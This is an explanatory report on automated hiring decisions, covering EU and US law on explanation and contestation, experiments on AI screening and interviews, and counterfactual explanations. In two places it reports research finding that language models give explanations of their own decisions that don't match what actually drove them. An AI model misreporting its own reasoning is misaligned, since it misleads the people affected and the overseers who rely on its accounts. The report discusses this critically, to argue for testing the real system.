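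An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the firm to tell the woman it had scored what data and formula it had used, what value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either. The company must explain the process even when it is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to show the person how far different data would have changed the result.

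Suppose the clerk's software adds two points for each year of payroll experience and the parser counted four years. The employer could usefully tell her, "We counted four years of payroll experience. With six, you would have passed." She has seven, so she would see the mistake. If the employer instead wrote, "We considered your experience, education and skills," she would not learn how the software reached 66, and the explanation would probably fall short of the court's standard. Her general right of access would also let her check the underlying data, so she wouldn't depend on the employer choosing the right example.

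An explanation is harder to give when software ranks applicants, because a change in her file moves her relative to everyone else. The employer could rerun the ranking with seven years in her file and tell her whether she would have reached the top 30. If the software is a language model, the employer would have to run a test like this. Asking the model why it rejected her isn't a safe substitute, because Roy and colleagues found that models' justifications often didn't match their decisions, and the court requires an account of what actually happened.

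The ruling is strongest on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one, and the court held that the GDPR forbids such a blanket rule. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person receives. In Colorado, the employer can withhold a trade secret if it tells the applicant it is doing so. The European rule allows an independent review first, although the clerk may need to start a formal dispute to get one.

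### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies most software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. An employer must tell applicants that it is using such a system on them, even if the system only helps a person decide. An applicant can also ask for a clear explanation of a decision's main elements and the AI's role in it, if the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

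These duties would cover many decisions that Article 22 does not. If a recruiter reads the clerk's file alongside the score and then rejects her, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply, but the AI Act's duties could. The act doesn't give her a right to have the decision reviewed, so she might get a good explanation of a mistake and still have to rely on the employer's goodwill to fix it.

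She will have to wait for most of this. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through a regulation that, according to the law firm Cooley, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply to hiring software. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* both give the new date as December 2, 2027 for the group of uses that includes employment. The policy database Digital Policy Alert lists the duty to inform people among the postponed rules. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the act, but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so applicants probably can't use it earlier. Systems already on the market by the new date will generally be exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly.

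Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the ban as covering recruitment. A tool that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from her tone of voice is therefore illegal even if she agrees to it, whereas in Illinois her consent would satisfy the video act. The European ban doesn't cover software that scores a written transcript of the same interview, so an employer could still use AI to judge her enthusiasm from her choice of words.

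### The case for a right to contest

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on audits and impact assessments, which examine a whole system. The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, including those of private companies. They draw on the theory of due process, in which a hearing can correct errors, restrain arbitrary power and let people take part in decisions about their lives. An audit does little to involve the people being judged. It also can't show that the clerk has worked in payroll for seven years, which she could easily tell a reviewer.

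There are good objections to relying on appeals. They cost money and reduce the savings that led employers to buy the software. Reviewers may trust the software too much to overrule it. Each appeal also corrects only one case. If the parser misreads 40 two-column résumés and two of those applicants appeal, the other 38 stay rejected unless the employer investigates the cause. Kaminski and Urban want contestation to supplement system-wide rules, which addresses this last objection better than the first two.

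They sort procedures for contesting decisions along two lines: whether the law spells out the procedure or leaves it open, and whether it also sets criteria for who should win. They illustrate the four combinations with existing laws:

| | Procedure left open | Procedure spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a procedure | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions | US rules on removing material from websites over copyright complaints |
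| Procedure and criteria for the outcome | The European "right to be forgotten", under which people ask search engines to remove results about them | The US Fair Credit Billing Act, on disputed credit card charges |

The GDPR falls into the least demanding category. Article 22 doesn't set a deadline for the review or specify what the clerk must show to get the rejection overturned. An employer could have a recruiter reconsider her file two months later, confirm the rejection in one line, and claim to have followed the law.

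The credit card law is a more useful model for her. It defines a billing error, gives the customer 60 days to dispute one in writing, and requires the card issuer to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. Meanwhile, the issuer can't try to collect the disputed amount. The equivalent in hiring would be to keep the job open during the dispute, which would be expensive if 370 people could each delay an appointment. A cheaper version might give the employer five working days to correct a factual error and rescore the file before filling its interview list.

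The copyright rules show that speed has drawbacks too. A website that removes material promptly after a complaint gets legal protection, so it has a reason to remove the material before checking whether the complaint is valid. A hiring procedure could create a similar bias if employers found it easier to confirm every rejection than to investigate any of them.

### How often do applicants use these rights?

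No published figures appear to exist on how many job applicants invoke Article 22, how many get a human review or how many decisions change. After more than eight years, that is a serious gap in the evidence for the European model. Even with figures, a low number of requests would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that employers rarely let software decide alone or that applicants rarely find out when they do.

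Parviainen (2026), in *AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Turku, gives reasons to suspect the second. No authority systematically checks recruitment software before employers use it. If regulators lack the resources to investigate, applicants and the groups that represent them have to find violations themselves, often without the information they need. Parviainen suggests that courts could help by shifting the burden of proof to the employer sooner when its system is opaque. But even applicants who win may receive only money, because the job is no longer available.

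The two credit cases support this pessimism about enforcement, because both took years and few people would persist that long over one job application. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. In the Austrian case, a court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The decision became final, but the Viennese authority responsible refused to enforce it, saying the firm had done enough, although the firm had provided nothing new. More than five years later, the woman who had been refused a €10 phone contract was still trying to find out why.

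Regulators can find out more by inspecting the tools. The UK kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and in November 2024 its Information Commissioner's Office published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment software. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. Applicants could not have discovered these practices from a rejection email. The office made almost 300 recommendations. The companies had agreed to the audits, so the results may not represent the worst of the industry.

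### The recruiter who only clicks "confirm"

An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process. Suppose a recruiter receives the software's list of 370 rejections and approves them all in half an hour, or about five seconds each. European regulators don't accept this as human involvement, because somebody who routinely applies the software's results has no real influence on them. The SCHUFA ruling is consistent with this view, since the court considered how strongly the lender relied on the score.

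At least one court has applied the principle to workers. Netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* mentions that Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that humans had little more than a symbolic role in Uber's decisions to shut several drivers out of the app, and treated those decisions as automated. The drivers had the support of a union and an advocacy group, and their working relationship with Uber gave them more records to argue from than a rejected applicant has.

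A recruiter who merely rubber-stamps the software's decision therefore doesn't take away the clerk's legal right, but may well keep her from using it. If the employer tells her that a person made the decision, she can't tell that the recruiter spent only five seconds on it. A regulator could find out by checking when the recruiter opened each file and how often anyone overruled the software. The time spent and the documents opened would be better evidence than the rate of agreement, because a recruiter who always agrees with the software may simply be using a good tool.

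### Proposals to change Article 22

The European Commission has proposed loosening the article as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The European Trade Union Institute also concluded in a study that the package would weaken workers' data rights, netzpolitik.org reported in November.

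Member states seem less keen on this change. A draft of their first compromise text left out the proposal on Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on a common position on October 21, 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the position also aims to protect trade secrets, which could matter to anyone seeking the kind of explanation the CJEU described. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

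## Experiments on disclosure, explanation and appeal

No published figures show how often European applicants contest automated decisions, and the procedures in Colorado and California have not started yet. Experiments give some idea of how people respond to notices, explanations and appeals. Most measure how fair a process seems to participants, which is much easier than measuring whether it corrects mistakes.

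### How fair does screening software seem?

*Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures* reports four experiments that Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the first, 249 people imagined applying for a job that suited them. The researchers told one group that a hiring manager would screen the résumés, another that an algorithm alone would, and a third that a manager would with an algorithm's help. Participants rated the fairness of the process from 0 (extremely unfair) to 10 (extremely fair). The average rating was 7.95 for the manager alone, 4.97 for the manager with an algorithm's help, and 3.79 for the algorithm alone.

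Adding a manager to the algorithm recovered only about 1.2 of the 4.2 points. California's rules on automated decisions don't require notice when a recruiter is properly involved, but these participants objected to the software even when a manager was using it.

People usually rate a process as fairer when they get the outcome they want. In the second experiment, 272 people learned whether they had made the shortlist, and then whether a manager or an algorithm had decided. Those shortlisted by a manager gave an average fairness rating of 7.30, compared with 5.11 for those shortlisted by an algorithm. Ratings from people shortlisted by an algorithm did not differ significantly from those of people rejected by a manager.

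In the third experiment, with 282 people, participants doubted that an algorithm could recognize what was distinctive about them. This doubt accounted for 48% of the gap in fairness ratings by one statistical method and 31% by a more cautious one. In the fourth, 270 people rated a manager or an algorithm, and half of them also read that this evaluator could grasp "the meaning and nuances of a resume". The description narrowed the gap by about 1.1 points, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the narrowing came from lower ratings for the manager.

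That description resembled a vendor's brochure. It contained no criteria that an applicant could check, and the company in the scenario was fictional. If such text can raise a fairness rating, an employer could improve its ratings without improving its software.

The ratings have other weaknesses. Nobody was applying for a real job, and 37% of the people recruited failed attention checks, although the main results were similar with them included. In the first experiment, participants said they were about equally likely to apply whoever did the screening, so a low fairness rating, though a real complaint, doesn't reliably predict that someone won't apply.

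### Does disclosure drive applicants away?

Two experiments with real job seekers measured what people did, and their results differ. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes one with 4,562 job seekers and a service that matches people with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI did the matching. It was the same whether they said people did the matching or didn't say who did it.

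These job seekers behaved as if no notice meant no AI, so a notice gave them information that changed their decision. This also suggests why an employer might not give notice unless a law requires it. If 400 people would apply without a notice and only 300 would apply with one, an employer that discloses its AI use gets a smaller pool than a rival that doesn't. The people who still apply benefit, because with 30 interviews available, their average chance of getting one rises from 7.5% to 10%.

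Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most of the applicants to record answers to interview questions on a widely used platform, telling some that AI would evaluate the recordings and others that the hiring team would. The completion rate was three percentage points lower among those told AI would evaluate them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a drop of about seven points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect.

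The recorded interview itself put off far more people. Of the applicants who only had to confirm that they were still interested, 85% did so. Among those invited to a live video call (only 94 people), 68% took part. Of those asked to record an interview, 40% completed it. Applicants with degrees dropped out at a similar rate, and women were about five percentage points less likely than men to finish. In a separate survey experiment with 606 people, participants expected more competition in recorded interviews and considered them less fair.

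The difference between the two experiments may come from timing. Avery and colleagues' applicants already knew they had passed the first stage, so they had more to lose by leaving. Many of those most averse to automation may also have quit because of the recording, regardless of who would evaluate it. A legislature that wants notice to help people avoid bad tools would do better to require notice before people apply, as Illinois proposed in May 2026.

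### Guessing what the software wants

People who stay may change how they present themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with a total of 13,342 participants. People who expected AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, because they assumed that AI values analysis.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 6.00 for an analytical approach if they expected an AI assessor and 5.59 if they expected a person. For an intuitive approach, the averages were 4.20 and 4.82. The researchers withheld details of the task, so participants had to guess what would count.

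A smaller test used real applications on Upwork, a website for freelancers. The researchers posted two versions of an event-planning job, one with an AI assessor and one with a human assessor, and 278 people applied. On a scale from strongly intuitive (1) to strongly analytical (7), applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average when the assessor was an AI and 4.02 when it was a human. The researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment, but the difference was in the same direction as in the controlled studies.

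Another study asked people to describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. Those who switched from a human assessor to an AI described themselves as more analytical the second time, and those who switched from an AI to a human described themselves as less so. People facing an AI also called themselves more analytical than a group who had no assessor in mind, which suggests that they were adjusting their answers for the AI.

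A vague notice could therefore hurt both the payroll clerk and the employer. Suppose she reads "AI will assess your interview" and decides to talk about spreadsheets. If the tool also scores how she deals with upset colleagues, she has left out one of her strengths, and the employer learns less about her. Telling her that the interview covers accuracy and dealing with colleagues would leave her less to guess, though these studies don't establish how much that would help.

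Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based tests. The company hadn't told them who or what would assess the results, but they mostly suspected an algorithm. Those with stronger suspicions reported adjusting their behavior slightly more.

### When applicants can choose a human interviewer

If refusing the software means losing the job, a high consent rate is weak evidence of what applicants think of it. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment in which refusing carried much less risk. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits call-center workers in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. A recruiter interviewed applicants in the first group, and an AI voice agent interviewed those in the second by phone.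 Applicants in the third group, which had 13,396 applications, could choose between the two.

Of the applicants who chose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants who didn't respond to a remote invitation in time received a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. The call might have favored the AI, since these applicants were already talking to it. But at the company's offices, where a human recruiter asked applicants to choose, 69% picked the AI.

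Most of these applicants chose not to have a human interviewer, which is good evidence that pressure isn't the only reason people accept AI in hiring.

This is weaker evidence that applicants trusted AI to judge them, because in all three groups a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardized test and made the hiring decision. The AI agent told applicants this at the start of the call. The payroll clerk would be agreeing to something different, because the software in her case both scores and rejects her.

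Convenience may explain much of the choice. The condition for agreeing to an evaluation needs one more term here, because a human interview also costs time and discomfort. Call that cost *h*. As before, *a* and *r* are the applicant's chances of an offer if she accepts or refuses the AI, *V* is the value of the job to her, and *c* is the cost of the AI interview. She chooses the AI when

(*a* − *r*) × *V* > *c* − *h*.

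Applicants could talk to the AI as soon as the invitation arrived, while a recruiter usually took longer to reach them, so *c* may often have been smaller than *h*. The chance of an offer was similar either way. In the groups without a choice, 9.73% of applicants got an offer after an AI interview and 8.70% after a human one. If the job was worth $500 more to an applicant than her next best option, that difference was worth about $5, and saving a few days of waiting could easily matter more.

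Attitudes to AI made some difference, but less than one might expect. Among surveyed applicants who thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65% still chose the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected a good effect. People can evidently dislike where a technology is heading and still use it because it is available in the evening.

The experiment also contains some evidence of pressure to accept the AI. When applicants had a choice, 22% preferred a person, but in the group assigned to the AI, only about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it. If the groups were otherwise alike, roughly three-quarters of the people who would have chosen a recruiter went along with the AI when the company didn't offer one. This estimate is rough because the 5% covers only interviews with transcripts and leaves out people who never took the call. Some of the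 22% may also have had only a mild preference. Still, an employer that counted consent in the AI-only group would have failed to identify most of the applicants who preferred a person.

Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair, whereas Lavanchy and colleagues found a large gap. Only 14% of those invited to the survey completed it, but they had been through the interview themselves. Reports of gender discrimination by the interviewer were less common with AI (3.3% compared with 6.0%). A review, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), cites earlier studies in which perceived fairness and control differed for highly automated interviews. The results may disagree because of the technology, the country, or because a person made the decision in this study.

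A later version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The recruitment company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.

### When the choice counts against the applicant

Letting applicants choose between AI and a recruiter can hurt them if the employer treats the choice as evidence of their ability. In the Philippine experiment, applicants who chose the AI later scored a little lower on the company's tests, averaging 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skills compared with 49.8 for those who chose a recruiter. An employer that noticed this could count a preference for the AI slightly against every applicant who had it, including someone who chose the AI only because she worked during the day.

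Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes a model that Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi built from the experiment. It compares three situations:

| What employers and applicants do | Effect on employers | Effect on applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Employers ignore the choice | Worse off, with more weak hires | Better off overall |
| Employers use the choice, and applicants don't know | Better off | Strong applicants gain and weak ones lose |
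| Employers use the choice, and applicants know | Slightly better off | Strong applicants gain slightly and weak ones lose |

The first situation is good for applicants, but an employer has a financial reason to move to the second. In both situations where the employer uses the choice, weaker applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. (A "weak" applicant here is a poor match for the job, so part of her loss is simply more accurate hiring.)

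An applicant's right to refuse screening software protects her better if the people who decide on her application can't see that she refused. In the Philippines, recruiters who handled remote applications couldn't see whether an applicant had chosen her interviewer or received one at random, but recruiters at the company's offices could, because they had asked applicants to choose. California forbids employers to retaliate against people who opt out, but an employer could argue that drawing an inference from the choice isn't retaliation. Hiding the choice from recruiters would avoid that argument.

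Chicago Booth suggests that policymakers might instead require employers to assign screening methods arbitrarily. Applicants' choice of method could not become a signal because they would no longer have one, even if they had a strong reason to want a human interviewer.

### What explanations, human oversight and appeals add

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanation, human oversight and appeal together. Their experiment concerned loans rather than jobs. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whose request for a loan a bank had rejected, and varied four features of the story at random:

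- **Explanation.** Everyone saw what information Kim had given the bank. Half also learned how much each item had counted and what changes would have led to approval.
- **Human oversight.** The system was either fully automated or passed a case to a bank employee when its confidence was low.
- **Appeal.** Kim had no appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person for a completely new decision on the original information.
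- **Stakes.** The loan was for a house or a holiday.

Participants then rated the fairness of the information, the procedure and the process overall. Explanations improved the ratings for information, and the possibility of appeal affected the ratings for procedure. Both kinds of rating were linked to overall fairness. The researchers found no evidence that oversight or the size of the stakes mattered.

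The group without an explanation still saw a list of the information the bank had asked for. The researchers considered this a reasonable baseline because an earlier study by Schoeffer and colleagues had found that people who were told the factors, but not how they counted, felt no better informed than people given no explanation. New York City's notices and the rules proposed in Illinois go little further than such a list. If the finding carries over to hiring, a notice that says "we assess work experience, education and skills" may satisfy the law without making applicants feel better informed.

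Being able to appeal didn't fully satisfy people either, as some participants still gave low ratings for how much voice Kim had and how much influence Kim had over the outcome. Other research on appeals is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite a study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness. They also cite work by Lyons and colleagues that compared types of review, but note that rating an appeal is different from rating a decision process that includes one.

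The effect of human oversight depends on what the person does. In a later study for her dissertation, Yurrita Semperena found that human intervention did increase perceived fairness, and that it mattered who the decision-maker was, what kind of model the organization used and where the data came from. The employee in the loan experiment stepped in only when the software's confidence was low. That arrangement wouldn't help the payroll clerk, because software that has wrongly recorded four years of experience can score that figure with full confidence.

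### Feeling heard and getting a mistake corrected

None of these experiments measured whether an appeal corrected a wrong decision, because nobody in them appealed a rejection. Kim's loan was fictional, so no reviewer could find that the bank had made a mistake. Lavanchy and colleagues asked for ratings, and the field experiments counted completed interviews, choices, job offers and later employment.

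A procedure can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose an employer rejects 370 people, 20 of them because of a parsing error, and tries two kinds of appeal. The friendly appeal lets people write at length and sends a considerate reply, but the reviewer sees only the profile that the software extracted. The plain appeal asks which recorded fact is wrong, and the reviewer opens the original résumé. The results below are invented:

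| | Friendly appeal | Plain appeal |
|---|---|---|
| People who appeal | 60 | 60 |
| Victims of the parsing error among them | 10 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 9 |
| Average fairness rating out of 10 | 7 | 5 |

People surveyed would prefer the friendly appeal, although it corrects none of the ten mistakes. Even the plain appeal does not help the ten wrongly judged people who never appealed.

The two appeals in the loan experiment would also work differently for the clerk. Sending new information to the same system would let her fix the error only if she knows that the software missed three years. A new decision by another person could help her even if she doesn't know what went wrong, as long as the reviewer reads her résumé rather than the faulty profile.

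Researchers could measure how well appeals correct mistakes by planting known errors in a set of applications, randomly assigning different appeal procedures, and counting how many errors each procedure fixed. They would also have to count the correct decisions that reviewers overturned, because a reviewer who accepted every appeal would fix every error brought to her. An employer could run this test on fictional applications so that no real applicant was put at risk.

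### Second opinions from people

Counting how often reviewers overturn the software isn't enough, because people also disagree with one another. Avery and colleagues had four professional evaluators score the same 100 interviews, and the correlation between their scores was 0.66, which the paper describes as high agreement. If two such evaluators each passed the top 30%, and their scores followed a bell curve, one would pass about one in six of the people the other rejected.

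An employer could therefore report that human review changes about 17% of rejections even when reviewers have found no errors. The clerk might still welcome another try with a different evaluator, but the second decision would be as random as the first, and it wouldn't necessarily restore the three years missing from her file.

The evaluators had other habits that matter for review. Their scores varied with the time of day, the first answer tended to influence their scores for later ones, and they bunched their ratings together. The AI tool on the same platform scored only transcripts, and its scores showed these patterns less. It also gave women and Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants higher scores than the evaluators did. The share of women on shortlists based on its scores was over ten percentage points higher.

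Its scores were generally at least twice as good as the evaluators' at predicting how applicants were doing a year later. The measures were whether they had a new job or role, whether unemployed applicants had found work, and how senior their latest position was. This is evidence against assuming that a human reviewer will be more accurate. However, finding a job depends partly on how other employers screen people. If many of them use similar software, the scores could predict who gets hired better than they predict who can do the work.

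An appeal should give the reviewer something the software lacked, such as a corrected record or the reason for a career break. A reviewer who sees only the same information may just replace one imperfect judgment with another.

### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant can supply that missing information only if they know what the software got wrong. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the result. The software counted four years of payroll experience for the clerk. If it awards two points for each year, six years would have raised her score from 66 to the cut-off of 70.

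Let *x* be the record the software read and *f*(*x*) its score. A counterfactual explanation presents another record, *x*′, that is close to *x* and has *f*(*x*′) ≥ 70. Many records usually meet this condition, and whoever designs the explanation decides which of them counts as close. If a bookkeeping certificate adds five points, the clerk would score 71 with one, so the employer could truthfully tell her about the certificate and leave out the experience.

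The wording can decide whether she finds the mistake:

| What the employer writes | What the clerk is likely to conclude |
|---|---|
| "With two more years of payroll experience, you would have passed." | Seven years wasn't enough, so she needs nine |
| "With a bookkeeping certificate, you would have passed." | She should take a course |
| "We counted four years of payroll experience. With six, you would have passed." | The software missed three of her years |

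All three sentences describe the software accurately. The first gives her only the difference between *x* and *x*′, which she naturally adds to her real experience instead of the software's figure. The second could lead her to spend months studying and pay for a course, although her true record already scores 72. Both are advice for next time. She can learn what *x* contained only from the third, and she needs that information to appeal.

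People seem to want to know both what would have changed a decision and how much each factor affected it. Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues showed 58 people five kinds of explanation for a rejected home loan. The favorite, with 43% of the votes, combined a counterfactual with a list of how much each factor had raised or lowered the result. A counterfactual alone got 16%. The combination also came first when participants picked the explanations that would best help someone contest the decision.

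About half of the 58 said they would want to contest the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten objected to the use of AI at all. A right to correct facts, like Colorado's, would not satisfy them. The clerk could use it to show that she has seven years of experience, but not to argue that a bookkeeping certificate shouldn't count for more than two years of payroll work.

### When the explanation isn't the real reason

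A counterfactual explanation is useful only if it is true of the software that made the decision. Some systems are too complicated to describe directly, so a vendor might build a simpler model that usually gives the same result and take its explanations from that. Suppose the simpler model counts all payroll work, but the real one counts only jobs with "payroll" in the title. The employer tells a rejected clerk that six years of payroll work would have been enough. She proves that she has seven, but the real software rejects her again because her title for three of those years was "accounts assistant".

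Roy and colleagues found that a language model's explanation of its own decision is unreliable. The explanation might cite a job applicant's experience when the decision actually depended on the layout of her résumé.

The employer can solve both problems by changing the file and running it through the real system. If the clerk passes with seven years in the record and nothing else changed, the explanation holds for her case. A language model may give different answers to the same file, so the employer would have to repeat the test. If the original file passes in 2 of 20 runs and the corrected one in 17, the missing years almost certainly mattered. If the corrected file passes in only 3, the employer should look for another reason.

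The same method can check a suspicion of discrimination. The employer, or an outside expert with access to the software, could change only the name on the clerk's résumé and compare the scores over many runs. A consistent difference would be strong evidence that the name affected her own score, which an impact ratio cannot provide. No difference would rule out the name, but the tester would have to vary other details separately, such as a women's college or a gap for childcare.

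At about one file per second, the employer could rescore all 370 rejected applicants in just over six minutes, while a person would need more than 90 hours to review them properly. The employer could therefore let every applicant correct her extracted profile and get a new score before recruiters choose whom to interview. The clerk would then have a realistic chance of having her three years restored while the job was still open. The employer would have to keep the version of the software it used, and someone would still have to handle disputes that involve more than a misread fact.

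### Contesting a decision with help

The experiments mostly treat an appeal as something a person does alone. Yurrita Semperena also interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, and found that their ability to contest a decision depended on officials who would help them understand what had happened and on support from third parties.

For job applicants, a union, a legal clinic or an advocacy group could fill that role. The clerk knows only that the software misread her résumé. A clinic that collected the extracted profiles of 40 rejected applicants could notice that all had used two columns, and ask the employer to rescore everyone whose résumé had that layout, including people who had never thought of appealing.
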